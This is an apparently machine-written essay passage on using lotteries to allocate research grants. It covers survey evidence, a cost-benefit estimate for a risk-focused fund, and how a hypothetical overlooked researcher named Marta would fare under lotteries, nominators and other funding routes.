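The Health Research Council of New Zealand has used a lottery since 2013 for its Explorer Grants, which support unconventional health research. *The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding* (Liu, Choy and colleagues, 2020) reports a survey of the grants' applicants. Of those who answered, 63 per cent supported the lottery, and most said it hadn't changed how long they spent on their applications. Fewer than half of those contacted replied, and winners were more supportive than losers.

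The British Academy, which funds research in the humanities and social sciences, began a trial of partial lotteries for its small grants in 2022. It has reported more applications from ethnic minority scholars since then. The lottery may have encouraged people who expected reviewers to overlook them, but publicity about the trial could have had the same effect.

A lottery among applicants who pass screening gives a stranger the same chance as a reviewer's old colleague. It doesn't help strangers whom reviewers reject at screening or who never apply.

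Saving reviewers' time is, on its own, a weak reason for an existential-risk fund to use a lottery. Suppose 60 people pass the screening for 30 stipends of $60,000. Evaluating every finalist once more, at $150 each, would cost $9,000. If the evaluator's reliability is 0.2, her top 30 would be about 0.36 standard deviations better than 30 people chosen at random. If the standard deviation of the finalists' value is a fifth of their average value, the gain is about 7 per cent, worth nearly $130,000 on $1.8 million of stipends. The case for a lottery is stronger if the evaluator favours people she knows, or if the fund wants a fair comparison between people it funded and people it didn't.

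Polishing a proposal that would already pass the screening doesn't improve an applicant's chances, but entering a second one does. If each entry has a 50 per cent chance, someone with two qualifying proposals has about a 75 per cent chance of winning at least once. AI makes the second proposal easy to write, so the fund should allow only one entry per person.

### Whether each method would reach Marta

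Suppose Marta is as able as anyone a fund will consider this year, but no evaluator has heard of her and she hates promoting herself. She tests water samples for a city and researches viruses in the evenings.

She might find the Transformative AI Fund's form online, then discover that her project qualifies only if it relates to AI. She could describe it as a defence against viruses designed with AI, which may well be true, but she would feel she was exaggerating the connection. BlueDot Impact's career grants cover biosecurity, so that form would suit her better, but she would probably describe her work so modestly that a busy reader might overlook it.

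A partial lottery would be easier for her because she would need only to show that her plan was sound, though she would still have to enter. A promise of privacy would help if she feared publicity, but not if she found it painful to ask for money at all.

Secret nominators would probably miss her, because she has no record of achievement and the people who know her work run a municipal laboratory. She would be nominated only if the donor had thought to ask someone like her boss.

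The programmer who worked with her for three years already knows how good she is. He might not be able to afford a $60,000 stipend, but $5,000 would let her take a month of unpaid leave to test her method properly. He could also tell a Lightcone Commons evaluator about her, since evaluators can recommend people who haven't applied. If the evaluator wanted a written application, the programmer could describe her strengths and she could explain the viruses, because the platform lets several people edit a form together.
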